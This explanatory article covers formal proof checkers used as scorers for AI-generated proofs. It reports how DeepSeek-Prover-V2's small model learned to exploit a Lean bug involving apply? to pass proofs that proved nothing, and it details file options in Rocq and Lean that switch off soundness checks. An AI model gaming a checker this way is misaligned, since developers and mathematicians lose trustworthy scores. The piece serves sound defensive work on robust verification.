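# Proof assistants and formal checkers as scorers for machine-generated proofs and programs

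## What a formal checker decides and what it takes on trust

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking every step. The best-known examples are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Mathematicians use them to verify theorems, and engineers use them to prove that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what the program must do. Engineers also use SMT-based verifiers such as Dafny and Verus, which turn an annotated program into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver to prove.

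Both kinds of tool now serve as scorers. A language model can produce candidate proofs and programs much faster than anyone can read them, and a formal checker can accept or reject each one without human help. A formal checker is much harder to cheat than a test suite, which covers only the inputs someone thought to include, or another model's opinion, which a confident tone may sway. But in 2025 and 2026 developers and researchers described machine-generated proofs and programs that passed a checker without doing the task. Some contained hidden placeholders or extra axioms, some relied on switched-off checks or bugs in the checker, and some proved a statement too weak to mean what its author intended. How a pass can go wrong depends on what the checker decides and what it takes on trust.

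### One theorem, from source text to verdict

The *Tactics* chapter of Lean's official tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, includes the simple theorem that if p and q are true, then "p and q and p" is true.

```
theorem test (p q : Prop) : p → q → p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  intro hp hq
  apply And.intro
  exact hp
  apply And.intro
  exact hq
  exact hp
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces two arbitrary propositions p and q, and states the claim. Each arrow in the claim means "implies". The tutorial lists the two assumptions before the claim instead, but the theorem is the same. The word `by` starts a list of tactics, which are commands that each build part of a proof automatically.

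Lean works through a file one command at a time. According to the *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter of the official manual, The Lean Language Reference, a parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator then translates the tree into Lean's core language, a much simpler language that spells out everything the user abbreviated or left implicit. The elaborator also runs the tactics. Each command can change how Lean reads the next one by adding definitions, notation, new syntax or new elaboration procedures. A proof file can also contain metaprograms, which are code that runs during this process and can perform arbitrary computations.

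The tactics in the example work backwards from the claim. `intro` assumes proofs of p and q, named hp and hq, and leaves p ∧ q ∧ p as the goal. `And.intro` combines a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of A ∧ B, so applying it splits the goal A ∧ B into two goals, A and B. `exact` closes a goal with a proof that is already available.

| Tactic | Goals left afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | p → q → p ∧ q ∧ p |
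| `intro hp hq` | p ∧ q ∧ p |
| `apply And.intro` | p, and q ∧ p |
| `exact hp` | q ∧ p |
| `apply And.intro` | q, and p |
| `exact hq` | p |
| `exact hp` | none |

The result is a proof term, which Lean prints as `fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, ⟨hq, hp⟩⟩`. This term is a function that takes two propositions and a proof of each, and returns a nested pair of proofs. The tutorial's shorter script for the same theorem produces an identical term.

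The term now goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks every finished proof against the rules of the logic. Lean treats a proposition as a type and its proofs as objects of that type, so checking a proof means checking that a term has the right type, as Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Propositions and Proofs* explains. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book for people who want to write their own kernel, sets out the steps. The kernel checks that no earlier declaration has the same name and that the statement is well formed. It then works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the type the user declared. In the example, hq has type q and hp has type p, so ⟨hq, hp⟩ has type q ∧ p, and the outer pair has type p ∧ q ∧ p. This matches the declared type, so the kernel accepts the proof. If a faulty tactic had produced ⟨hq, ⟨hq, hp⟩⟩, the kernel would have worked out the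 type q ∧ q ∧ p and rejected the proof.

Tactics can therefore be complicated and even buggy. According to the introduction to Lean's manual, a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness, because the kernel checks whatever term the tactic built. Course notes from MIT put code from language models in the same category as tactics and call both "untrusted search". A proof assistant is attractive as a scorer because a small program can check a proof without anyone needing to know how the model found it or whether the model understood it.

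### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a checker's acceptance to guarantee a valid proof. For Lean this includes the soundness of the logic, the implementation of the kernel, and the hardware and operating system. The developers keep the kernel small to limit what must be trusted. For instance, the kernel doesn't check termination or fill in missing parts of expressions, because the elaborator has already done both. The kernel's small size also makes it practical for other people to write independent kernels for the same logic. Such kernels exist in Rust and in Lean itself, and a proof that passes several of them can be wrong only if they all share a fault or the logic is unsound.

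*Type Checking in Lean 4* limits the short list of things to trust to proofs that someone exports from Lean into a file and checks separately. Anyone who just runs Lean on a source file and looks at the result also relies on the parser, the elaborator and everything else in the same process. Lean's normal routes for adding a theorem all pass through the kernel, but the system is so open that a metaprogram could, with some effort, add one that the kernel never checked. Replay addresses this by running all stored declarations and proofs through a kernel again from a clean state.

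### Placeholders and axioms

The kernel checks a proof relative to assumptions. In Lean, an axiom is a constant that someone declares to have a certain type without supplying a term for it. If the type is a proposition, the constant counts as a proof of that proposition even though nobody has proved it, and the kernel accepts later proofs that use it.

Lean's placeholder for unfinished proofs, `sorry`, works through this mechanism. It lets an author compile a file while gaps remain, as `Admitted` does in Rocq. The elaborator turns each `sorry` into a use of an axiom named `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. If the last line of the example were `sorry` instead of `exact hp`, the kernel would receive a pair whose final component is a use of `sorryAx` at type p, find that the types match, and accept the proof. Lean prints only a warning that the declaration uses `sorry`, so a scoring program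 that checks only for errors would record a pass.

The command `#print axioms` exposes the difference. It lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, including those that enter through other theorems. For the finished and the unfinished version of the example it prints, respectively:

```
'test' does not depend on any axioms
'test' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

Searching a theorem's dependencies matters because a gap can be in a lemma far from the main theorem. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, Lean's editor shows blue check marks next to a proved theorem even when a lemma it uses contains a `sorry`.

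Most finished proofs of any size do depend on some axioms. The Lean Language Reference has the example of `nextOdd`, a function that computes the next odd number and carries a proof that the result is odd. Its report reads:

```
'nextOdd' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

These are Lean's three standard axioms, and Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Axioms and Computation* explains each of them. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. A quotient groups the elements of a type by some relation, for example natural numbers by their remainder on division by 7, and `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in the quotient. `Classical.choice` returns an element of any type known to have at least one, without indicating which. These axioms imply the law of the excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false. A proof need not use all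 three. Colboubrani (2025) collected examples on the Lean community's forum of proofs that depend on none, on `propext` alone, on `Quot.sound` alone and on all three.

An axiom audit compares this report with the list of permitted axioms. Anything beyond the standard three needs an explanation, because Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. An example in Lean's *Axioms* proves that 2 = 5 in two lines, the first declaring a false statement as an axiom and the second drawing the conclusion from it.

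Some bad axioms are harder to spot. The same chapter discusses a principle, true in some programming languages, that a function which works on lists of any type cannot behave differently for different types. A competent programmer might well assume it. But with the excluded middle, one can define a function that returns the empty list when the elements are natural numbers and returns the list unchanged otherwise. This function violates the principle, so anyone who adds the principle as an axiom alongside the excluded middle can prove everything.

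### Verifiers without a small kernel

An SMT-based verifier instead uses a solver to search for a counterexample. Take a program that returns x if x is at least zero and −x otherwise, with the postcondition that the result r is never negative. The verifier translates the program into a formula, roughly "either x ≥ 0 and r = x, or x < 0 and r = −x", and adds the negation of the postcondition, r < 0. A solver, usually Z3 for Dafny and Verus, then checks whether any values of x and r satisfy the combined formula. If the solver reports that none do, the verifier accepts the program, since no run could then violate the postcondition. The user writes far less proof this way, but the solver normally produces no proof term that a small independent program could check. The trusted base therefore includes the entire solver and the translator that produced the formula, both large pieces of software.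 The solver may also run out of time or stop without an answer, in which case the verifier rejects a program that might be correct.

### The scoring loop

In machine learning, a model proposes a proof and the checker returns pass or fail. That result can guide the search for the next attempt or serve as the reward in training. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025) used it for both in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*. Their system is old by the field's standards, but the paper documents the process clearly.

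One example is a contest problem on finding the sum of all roots of (2x + 3)(x − 4) + (2x + 3)(x − 6) = 0. The model factored the left side into (2x + 3)(2x − 10), which gives the roots −3/2 and 5, and split the proof into two cases. In one attempt it closed the cases with `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic that needs an ordered number system. The formal statement is about complex numbers, which have no suitable order, so Lean reported an error. Another attempt made the same argument with the tactic `linear_combination`, and Lean accepted it. A human marker would probably have given the two attempts nearly the same grade, but here the reward is 1 for a verified proof and 0 for anything else.

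For training, the team selected about 4,500 theorem statements that an earlier version of the model could prove in some attempts but not in all. The choice follows from their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of candidate proofs for each theorem, and training then raises or lowers the probability of each candidate according to how its reward compares with the others in the group. In the usual form of GRPO the size of the push is

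A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the candidate's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. If a fraction s of the group passes, each passing proof gets A = √((1 − s)/s) and each failing one gets −√(s/(1 − s)). When all candidates pass or all fail, the rewards do not differ and the model learns nothing from that theorem. With 8 passes out of 16, each pass gets a push of 1. With a single pass out of 16 it gets about 3.9.

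This arithmetic can magnify the effect of a gap in the scorer. Suppose a theorem is too hard for the model, or even false, and one candidate in sixteen passes because the scoring program failed to detect a placeholder. Training then reinforces that candidate almost four times as strongly as it would a correct proof of a moderately easy theorem. Selecting theorems of middling difficulty makes such lopsided groups less common at the start of training but cannot rule them out.

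The search does not change the model. The model writes a whole proof, and Lean checks it. If the check fails, the program cuts the proof off at the first error and stores the tactics that worked as nodes in a tree. It then picks a node, not necessarily the latest, and asks the model to continue from there, with the remaining goals inserted as a comment. Since full proofs are rare, the search also gives the model credit for reaching new goals. The search ends when Lean finds no errors or the budget runs out, so a false pass also ends it. With these methods, Xin and colleagues reached 63.5% on miniF2F, a benchmark of high-school contest problems, and 25.3% on ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics.

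Google DeepMind's AlphaProof drew wide attention to the approach in July 2024. It combined reinforcement learning with search in Lean and solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Later provers have performed much better than both systems.

### Whether the statement means what it should

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The kernel can check the proof but not the intended meaning, which exists only in somebody's head or in an informal text. Better proof search therefore cannot ensure that the hand translation is faithful.

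The contest problem above shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the informal problem. In the formal version, the claim is that the elements of the set of all roots add up to 7/2. A set contains each element once, so a double root would count once, whereas "the sum of all the roots" in a textbook often counts it twice. This equation has two distinct roots, so the sum is the same either way. For (x − 1)² = 0, the formal sum would be 1 and the textbook sum 2, and the kernel would accept a proof that the sum is 1. The formal version also contains the answer, so the model only had to confirm 7/2, whereas the contestant had to find it.

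Lean users normally place the elaborator outside the trusted base, because a faulty elaborator cannot get a wrong proof past the kernel. In a Lean forum discussion (Nowak, Bailey and Böving 2025), Böving added that the elaborator may still mistranslate a statement, in which case the kernel checks a correct proof of something else. *Type Checking in Lean 4* mentions that a person could also deceive readers by redefining a concept deep in the dependencies where no referee will look, or by using Unicode characters that resemble familiar ones. The resulting theorem is logically sound, so a minimal kernel offers no protection against such deception.

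Contradictory hypotheses are a particularly simple way for a statement to go wrong. In Lean the negation ¬p is by definition the claim that p implies `False`, the proposition with no proof. Given a proof hp of p and a proof hnp of ¬p, one can apply the second to the first and obtain a proof of `False`, and from `False` the logic allows any conclusion at all. Theorem Proving in Lean 4 has the one-line version, in which q is an arbitrary proposition:

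```
example (hp : p) (hnp : ¬p) : q := False.elim (hnp hp)
```

A proof of this kind is vacuous. It is valid because the conclusion holds whenever the hypotheses do, but the hypotheses never all hold. Real examples are less obvious. A theorem might assume that a number is smaller than 3 in one place and larger than 5 in another, a page of definitions later. An axiom audit does not help, because the contradiction is in the theorem's own hypotheses, which are not axioms. Rute (2025), writing on the same forum, said that one simple way an AI-generated proof can look believable when it is not is to have inconsistent variables placed before the theorem. A reader who looks only at the theorem line would miss them. He added that such things had been rare so far but might become more common.

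### Honest and malicious proofs

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from, so The Lean Language Reference divides proof attempts into honest and malicious ones. An attempt is honest if its author's goal is to create a valid proof. It may contain mistakes, including bugs in its metaprograms, but no code that clearly serves only to get around the system. Malicious code is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. The malicious class explicitly includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs.

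The classes determine which precautions to take, so the model's lack of any intent to deceive hardly matters. An honest human author who happens to find a way to get a false theorem past Lean will normally report it or at least avoid it. Reinforcement learning makes a model that finds one more likely to use it again, because it gets the same reward of 1 as a real proof.

The manual is less definite about how far the precautions should go. Its strictest check uses Comparator, which compares the proved theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and replays the proof where the code that built it can't interfere. The developers consider this check necessary only in high-risk settings, such as proof marketplaces, high-reward competitions and unaligned AI. An ordinary language model that tries to prove an ordinary lemma belongs to the malicious class by definition, but it doesn't clearly fit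 any of these examples. A training run seems much closer to a high-reward competition, because a reward is attached to every proof.

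## A hidden placeholder in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was trained this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it at the end of April 2025 in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that the large model proved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F and 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The small model, writing proofs directly without first reasoning in words, unexpectedly solved 13 Putnam problems that the large model had missed, raising the total to 62.

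Ren and colleagues looked for the reason and found that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, which converts a cardinal number (the size of a set, finite or infinite) into a natural number. The large model's proofs did not use it. The researchers described its use as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning and printed two of the proofs that used it in an appendix.

Readers on the Lean community's forum examined the two proofs on 1 May, in a discussion Jiang (2025) had started called *DeepSeek-Prover V2*. Wang Jingting pointed out that both proofs used a tactic called `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. This tactic searches Lean's library for results that might apply to the current goal and prints suggestions. An author normally replaces `apply?` with one of the suggestions, so a finished proof rarely contains it.

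It took longer to find out why Lean had accepted the proofs. Auguste Poiroux ran all of DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs through Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and reported no problems. Pietro Monticone then pointed to an `apply?` in one of them. Over the next day, people suspected the interactive interface that passes code to Lean and returns its messages, then the editor's 500-message limit, then a separate bug in `#print axioms`. On 2 May, Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the problem to a three-line theorem that appeared to prove `False` in Lean 4.9.0 without any error or warning.

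### How the warning disappeared

When `apply?` finds nothing that closes the goal, it closes the goal anyway with a `sorry` placeholder, so that an author still working on the proof doesn't see an error there. Lean distinguishes a `sorry` that the author typed from a synthetic one, which Lean normally inserts after an error so it can continue with the rest of the file. Lean hides later errors that involve a synthetic `sorry` because they are usually consequences of the first error. This is safe only if whatever creates the synthetic `sorry` has already reported an error. Zhu found in the source code that `apply?` created a synthetic `sorry` without reporting an error.

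Usually this did no harm, because Lean prints a warning that a declaration uses `sorry` when it adds the finished theorem to its environment, the store of everything declared so far. In the faulty proofs, a second error stopped Lean before that step. Lean sorts types into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes such as a type that contains itself. Cardinal numbers exist at every level. If a proof mentions a cardinal number and nothing determines its level, Lean turns the level into a parameter, and it raises an error if that parameter does not occur in the theorem's statement. Lean hid the error message here because it contained the synthetic `sorry`, but the error still prevented Lean from sending the theorem to the kernel, adding it to the environment, or printing the warning.

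| Contents of the proof | Error or warning in Lean 4.9.0 | Does Lean add the theorem? |
|---|---|---|
| `apply?` finds nothing | warning about `sorry` | yes, with `sorryAx` |
| typed `sorry` and an undetermined universe level | error about the level | no |
| `apply?` finds nothing, and an undetermined universe level | none | no |

Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, classified this as a user interface bug, not a soundness bug. Nobody could use the apparent proof of `False` to prove anything else, because any later reference to it failed with an unknown identifier error. The classification is correct with respect to the logic, but that error gives little protection to a scoring program that grades each file separately and never refers to the theorem again. According to Huajian Xin, the V1.5 paper's first author, DeepSeek's earlier system relied on Lean's messages, and V2 should have used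 the same mechanism.

Forum members tried most of the usual ways to check a proof on the faulty examples:

| Check | Result in Lean 4.9.0 |
|---|---|
| VS Code, the usual editor for Lean | no error or warning |
| `lake build`, which compiles a whole project | success |
| lean4checker, which replays a compiled file through the kernel | success |
| `#print axioms` | unknown constant |
| Robert Lewis's autograder for student homework | declaration not found |
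| SafeVerify, which compares a proof with a target statement | theorem not found |

The file passed lean4checker because lean4checker can only recheck theorems that exist, and the file contained none. This pass is perhaps the most surprising, since replay is generally the stricter test.

Lean 4.13.0 had removed the bug before anyone on the forum knew of it. Zhu traced the fix to a change that moved the universe check later and let Lean continue after a failure. He also found a variant, involving a different kind of definition, that still worked in the then-current release. The developers fixed this variant within days, for version 4.20.0.

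A newer version of Lean would therefore have prevented this problem, but upgrading can break older proofs. When a forum user called RexWang reran the published miniF2F proofs in Lean 4.19.0, 73 failed, mostly because theorems in the library had been renamed. A model trained on the old names loses points for the same reason.

### Which results changed

*DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025), a summary for DeepSeek's team, lists one affected proof in miniF2F and two Putnam proofs by the 7B model, `putnam_2005_a4` and `putnam_2007_b4`. The miniF2F problem asks for a proof that n non-negative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least n. This follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The model stated that inequality as an intermediate claim but used `apply?` in place of a proof, which left out the entire difficulty of the problem.

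RexWang ran `#print axioms` on all 439 published miniF2F proofs, and all but the faulty one passed. That proof belonged to the validation half of the benchmark, so it did not affect the reported 88.9% on the test half. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, checked the large model's 49 proofs with SafeVerify and reported on 3 June that all had passed. The score fell from 49 to 47 because two of the formal statements were much easier than the original problems.

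Some early reactions went too far. InfoQ's *DeepSeek Launches Prover-V2 Open-Source LLM for Formal Math Proofs* quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, as saying that the forum discussion suggested "the PutnamBench proofs are nonsense". That was a fair description of the two printed proofs but not of the 49.

DeepSeek revised its paper in the summer, and members of Jiang's discussion noticed the new version in early August. In it, DeepSeek acknowledged that the 7B model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, but said that the 671B model's outputs did not show this behaviour. DeepSeek also deleted the faulty miniF2F proof from its download and lowered one entry in a table from 18 solved problems to 17. The forum user GasStationManager, who wrote SafeVerify, pointed out that the table covered the 671B model, so that model had probably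 used the bug too. This inference is not quite secure because, according to the original paper, the validation results came from the whole course of training, in which a 7B prover also took part.

### Why training makes the pattern more common

Ren and colleagues used GRPO with the same pass-or-fail reward as V1.5. In each round, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 theorems. If the only proof of a theorem to pass was a false pass, the usual form of GRPO would give it an advantage (its weight in the training update) of √31, or about 5.6. The team trained only on theorems that the model could already solve at least sometimes. But if they used the same checker to select those theorems, a theorem whose only passing proofs were false passes would have qualified.

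An earlier stage of training, expert iteration, had a similar weakness. The current model attempts the problems that remain unsolved, and every attempt that Lean accepts is added to the training data for the next model. The model finds real proofs for the easier problems first, which leaves the harder ones, so false proofs may make up a growing share of the newly accepted proofs.

Rute wondered why the model had not used `apply?` everywhere, since it could close any goal. The likely reason is that `apply?` on its own triggers the warning and earns no reward. It earned a reward only when the same proof also left a universe level undetermined, which ordinary proofs about natural numbers don't normally do. Once a few proofs had combined the two by chance, training could make the combination common. This would explain why the small model kept converting natural numbers to cardinals and back.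 Leni Aniva added that training had not gone on long enough for the pattern to replace all others. Nobody outside DeepSeek can say when the pattern arose without the training records.

### Proposals for sturdier training, and objections

Morrison thought that anyone who runs an AI pipeline should be responsible for checking that the theorem is actually in the environment. Rute replied that Lean needs to provide a robust and easy grading tool, because otherwise people will be lazy and not use one. Aniva suggested an option that forbids new axioms and placeholders for the rest of a file, but Mario Carneiro objected that a model could learn to switch it off.

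These ideas all aim to improve the checker. On 10 May, GasStationManager (2025) argued in *A more robust RL pipeline?* that this would lead to a constant arms race, because a model that explores enough will find any remaining flaw, and that training should instead be able to detect when the checker has failed. One way is to include canaries, theorem statements known to be false, among the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the checker is faulty. A variant includes both a statement and its negation, so nobody needs to know in advance which is false.

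GasStationManager warned that if developers discard every model that trips a canary, they may end up selecting models that exploit the checker everywhere except on canaries. Rute doubted that a language model would try to prove an obviously false statement, though it might attempt a less obvious one. DeepSeek's bug did not depend on whether the theorem was true, so plausible canaries would have had a fair chance of exposing it once the pattern was common.

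Another proposal adds a second language model that reads each accepted proof and judges it without access to Lean. Its training would use a proper scoring rule, which gives the model the best expected score when it reports its actual confidence. GasStationManager tested the basic idea in May 2025 on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since surpassed. Both identified the `apply?` line as a gap in the faulty miniF2F proof. But they also rejected a valid proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have three divisors, because they could not follow a long chain of tactics.

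GasStationManager also asked the two models to check only the outline of the faulty proof, and they wrongly confirmed that each intermediate claim was true. Zhu had already noticed an error in the claim about means. It raises the product of m numbers to the power 1/m, but in Lean 1/m here is division of natural numbers, which rounds down. For m = 2 the exponent is 0. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so the claim becomes that the average of any two non-negative numbers is at least 1, which is false for two zeros. The models had apparently checked the familiar inequality instead of the formula in the file. Such models could still be used to flag possible errors, but their approval would be weak evidence that a proof is correct.

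Rute questioned whether checkers must always have exploitable bugs. He wanted to extend lean4checker to list axioms and compare statements, and to have experts review the small amount of code involved. A fast version would run during training, and a slower, more rigorous one would run from time to time and on every published result. The community would refuse results that had not passed the rigorous version. GasStationManager agreed that such a tool was necessary but worried about projects that need a larger trusted base, such as those that rely on compiled code. Replying to Rute's earlier summary, GasStationManager had also recommended using the safest available checker during training, because slower training is less trouble than repairing a finished model. DeepSeek's case supports this recommendation, since a rigorous check at the end would have corrected the scores, but the model would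 still have learned the pattern.

### An audit of three provers

The pattern appeared again in August 2026. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested a search method in which a model proposes proof steps in plain English, rates them and writes complete Lean proofs based on them. A plan's score rises with the share of its proofs that the checker accepts, and these scores guide the rest of the search. For comparison, they had each model write the same number of proofs without search.

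Vamshi and Yang used three provers: DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a distilled 7B version of Kimina-Prover. The problems came from miniF2F, PutnamBench and two physics benchmarks, PhysLeandata and LeanPhysBench. They ran everything in Lean 4.15.0. For every proof that compiled and passed a scan for `sorry`, they appended `#print axioms`, compiled the file again and flagged the proof if the listed axioms included `sorryAx`.

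All the accepted proofs that the audit flagged came from DeepSeek's model on PutnamBench, which had 659 problems by then. The audit flagged none from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or the distilled Kimina prover on any benchmark.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted | Flagged | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Without search | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| With search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
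| With search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Without search, quadrupling the number of attempts added five accepted solutions, but the number left after the audit rose only from 9 to 10. Judging by accepted solutions alone would therefore badly overestimate the benefit of the larger budget. Search produced more flagged proofs, but at 128 attempts the flagged share was about the same with search (43%) as without it (44%). Each row is a single run, and Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the counts to the search method.

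Their example is `putnam_1997_b5`. The problem concerns towers of powers such as 2, 2² = 4 and 2⁴ = 16, and asks for a proof that the nth tower and the one before it leave the same remainder on division by n. For n = 3, both 16 and 4 leave remainder 1. The model's proof looks like an ordinary induction. In the induction step it tries several automatic tactics one after another, each wrapped in `try`, which lets Lean continue if a tactic fails. The last is `apply?`. The audit printed:

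```
'putnam_1997_b5' depends on axioms: [propext, sorryAx, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

When Vamshi and Yang removed the `apply?`, the proof no longer compiled.

They attribute the flagged proofs to the Lean 4.9.0 bug and conclude that it persists in 4.15.0. That seems doubtful, because the old bug kept the theorem out of the environment, whereas here the theorem exists and `#print axioms` can list its dependencies. The printed proof does not mention cardinals either. When Morrison tested `apply?` in Lean 4.15.0, Lean printed the usual warning about `sorry`. More likely, the scan searched the proof's text for the word `sorry`, which `apply?` does not put there, and ignored Lean's warning. If so, DeepSeek's model kept using `apply?`, a habit it acquired in training, after the bug was gone, and the proofs passed because of a different flaw in a different scoring program.

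### The check that would have been enough

`#print axioms` would have caught the faulty proofs in both cases, provided that the scoring program reads its output correctly. In Lean 4.9.0, the command reports that the theorem is unknown, so a program that only searches the output for `sorryAx` would find nothing and record a pass. For a pass, Rute therefore required that Lean print a list of axioms for the theorem and that the list contain only the three standard ones.

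The check adds one line to each file. Vamshi and Yang compiled every accepted proof a second time, but a scoring program can append the line before the first compilation. Most of the computation is in compiling the proof, which the scoring program has to do anyway. The slowest of DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs took several minutes and about 18 GB of memory in RexWang's test because the proof itself contains a large calculation.

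`#print axioms` does not catch every invalid proof. While investigating DeepSeek's proofs, Zhu found a separate bug in Lean 4.19.0 that made the command report no axioms for a theorem whose proof was a `sorry`. Lean did print an error for that file, so a scoring program must also check that the file compiles without errors. Neither check catches a file that changes the meaning of the theorem. David Xu showed this on the forum with a few lines that redefine the square root to return its input, after which Lean accepts a proof of √2 = 2 that uses no axioms. SafeVerify rejected his example because the theorem's statement no longer matched the target. Comparator also makes this comparison.

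## File options that switch off soundness checks in Rocq, Isabelle and Lean

In DeepSeek's case, a bug hid a warning that Lean should have printed. A proof file can also switch off a check openly, using commands built into Rocq, Isabelle and Lean.

The developers provide these options for ordinary reasons. Some checks are stricter than the logic requires and reject harmless definitions, so a user may want to deal with the rejection later. Other options save time while a long project is still changing. Rocq's compiler option `-vos`, for example, skips most of the proofs in a file so that people can start on a later file that needs only the statements. Rocq's manual warns users to compile everything in full at the end. Researchers may want to try an idea before making it fit the rules, and developers use debug options to find which part of the system is at fault.

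A file that uses one of these options normally compiles without an error. If it switches off Rocq's termination check and then proves `False`, the compiler still exits with status 0, which signals success. Rocq's interactive program, `rocq repl`, is even less suitable for scoring by exit status, because it continues to the next command after an error unless a flag is set to make it stop with status 1.

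### The termination check in Rocq

Rocq accepts a recursive function only if it can see that the recursion ends. The manual's chapter on inductive types defines addition in this way, here with different variable names:

```
Fixpoint add (x y : nat) {struct x} : nat :=
  match x with
  | O => y
  | S p => S (add p y)
  end.
```

A natural number is either `O` (zero) or `S p`, the successor of a number p. `Fixpoint` starts a recursive definition, and `{struct x}` marks x as the argument that has to shrink. To add 2 and 3, the function calls itself with 1 and 3, then with 0 and 3. The last call returns 3, and taking the successor twice gives 5.

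Rocq's termination check, called the guard check, examines only the form of the definition. The shrinking argument in each recursive call must be a part of the original argument, as `p` is a part of `S p`. The manual also gives a version of addition that takes the second number apart but names the first as the shrinking argument. Rocq rejects it because the recursive call passes the first number unchanged, although the function would terminate. Naming the second number instead fixes the definition.

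Rocq needs this check because, like Lean, it treats propositions as types, so a function from natural numbers to `False` counts as a proof that `False` holds if there is a natural number. Coq's *Commands*, another chapter of the manual, includes such a function:

```
Unset Guard Checking.
Fixpoint f (n : nat) : False := f n.
```

The first line turns the check off for the definitions that follow. The second defines a function `f` that takes a number and returns a proof of `False` by calling itself with the same number. The types match because `f n` is declared to have type `False` and the function's body is `f n`. Running `f 0` would never return, but Rocq checks the type without running the function to the end. It therefore accepts `f 0` as a proof of `False`, from which any theorem follows. With the check on, Rocq rejects the second line because `n` doesn't get smaller in the recursive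 call.

After Rocq accepts `f`, it prints that the function is "guarded on 1st argument". It prints the same message for `add`, which did pass the check, so a scoring program can't use the message to tell whether a function passed.

The chapter's other example, the Ackermann function, is harmless because it always terminates. The function takes two numbers. In its usual definition, some recursive calls reduce the first number, while another leaves it unchanged and reduces the second. Rocq's check requires a single argument that shrinks in every call, so it rejects the definition. A user can turn the check off or follow the manual's advice and put one recursive function inside another.

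*Controlling typing flags with commands (no attribute)* (SimonBoulier, 2019) proposed commands for turning Rocq's guard, positivity and universe checks on and off from within a file. Users can also exempt a single definition from the guard check by writing the attribute `bypass_check(guard)` in front of it.

### The positivity and universe checks

An inductive type is a type that someone defines by listing the ways to build its elements, called constructors. The natural numbers have the constructors `O` and `S`. The positivity check limits how a type may appear in its own constructors. Put roughly, a constructor may not take as an argument a function whose own input has the type that is being defined. Rocq's manual demonstrates the reason with this definition:

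```
#[bypass_check(positivity)]
Inductive I : Prop := not_I_I (not_I : I -> False) : I.
```

The only way to prove the proposition I is to supply a proof that I implies `False`. This resembles the liar paradox, and the contradiction takes three steps:

1. Suppose that i is a proof of I. It must contain a proof that I implies `False`, and applying that proof to i gives `False`. So I implies `False`.
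2. The constructor `not_I_I` turns the result of step 1 into a proof of I.
3. Applying the result of step 1 to the proof from step 2 gives `False`.

This example has no recursive function for the termination check to examine. In another of the manual's examples, the check wrongly accepts a recursive function. The type `Lam` has a single constructor, `lam`, which takes a function from `Lam` to `Lam`. The function `infinite_loop` takes an argument of the form `lam x` and calls itself on the result of applying `x` to that argument. The termination check treats this result as smaller than the argument, which is safe for types that satisfy the positivity condition, but `Lam` does not. If `x` returns its input unchanged, the argument stays the same and the recursion never ends. The example uses this to construct a term of type `False` with the termination check still on. A scoring program that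 verified only that the termination check was on would accept it.

`Unset Positivity Checking` turns off the positivity check for the rest of the file. The same flag controls a corresponding check on coinductive types, which describe infinite objects such as streams of numbers.

Rocq's universe check enforces the levels that prevent a type from containing itself. For example, a type meaning "there is a type X in `Set` with property P" cannot itself be in `Set`, because it refers to all of `Set` and has to be at a higher level. `Unset Universe Checking`, the attribute `bypass_check(universes)` and the compiler option `-type-in-type` all remove this restriction.

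According to the manual, turning off the termination or positivity check can make the system inconsistent, while turning off the universe check does make it inconsistent. The Ackermann function is harmless even unchecked, because it terminates. Without universe levels, however, `False` is provable even if nobody has written the proof.

### What Print Assumptions and rocqchk report

Rocq's counterpart to Lean's `#print axioms` is `Print Assumptions`. It lists everything unproved on which a theorem depends, directly or through other results, and prints "Closed under the global context" if there is nothing to list. The list also includes definitions that skipped one of the three checks. For the unchecked Ackermann function the manual has this output:

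```
Axioms:
ackermann is assumed to be guarded.
```

An author can't avoid this entry by turning the check back on later in the file, because the exemption stays with the definition. `Print Typing Flags` is much less useful to a scoring program because it prints only the current settings. If the author had restored the checks or used only the attributes, it would show all three checks as on at the end of the file.

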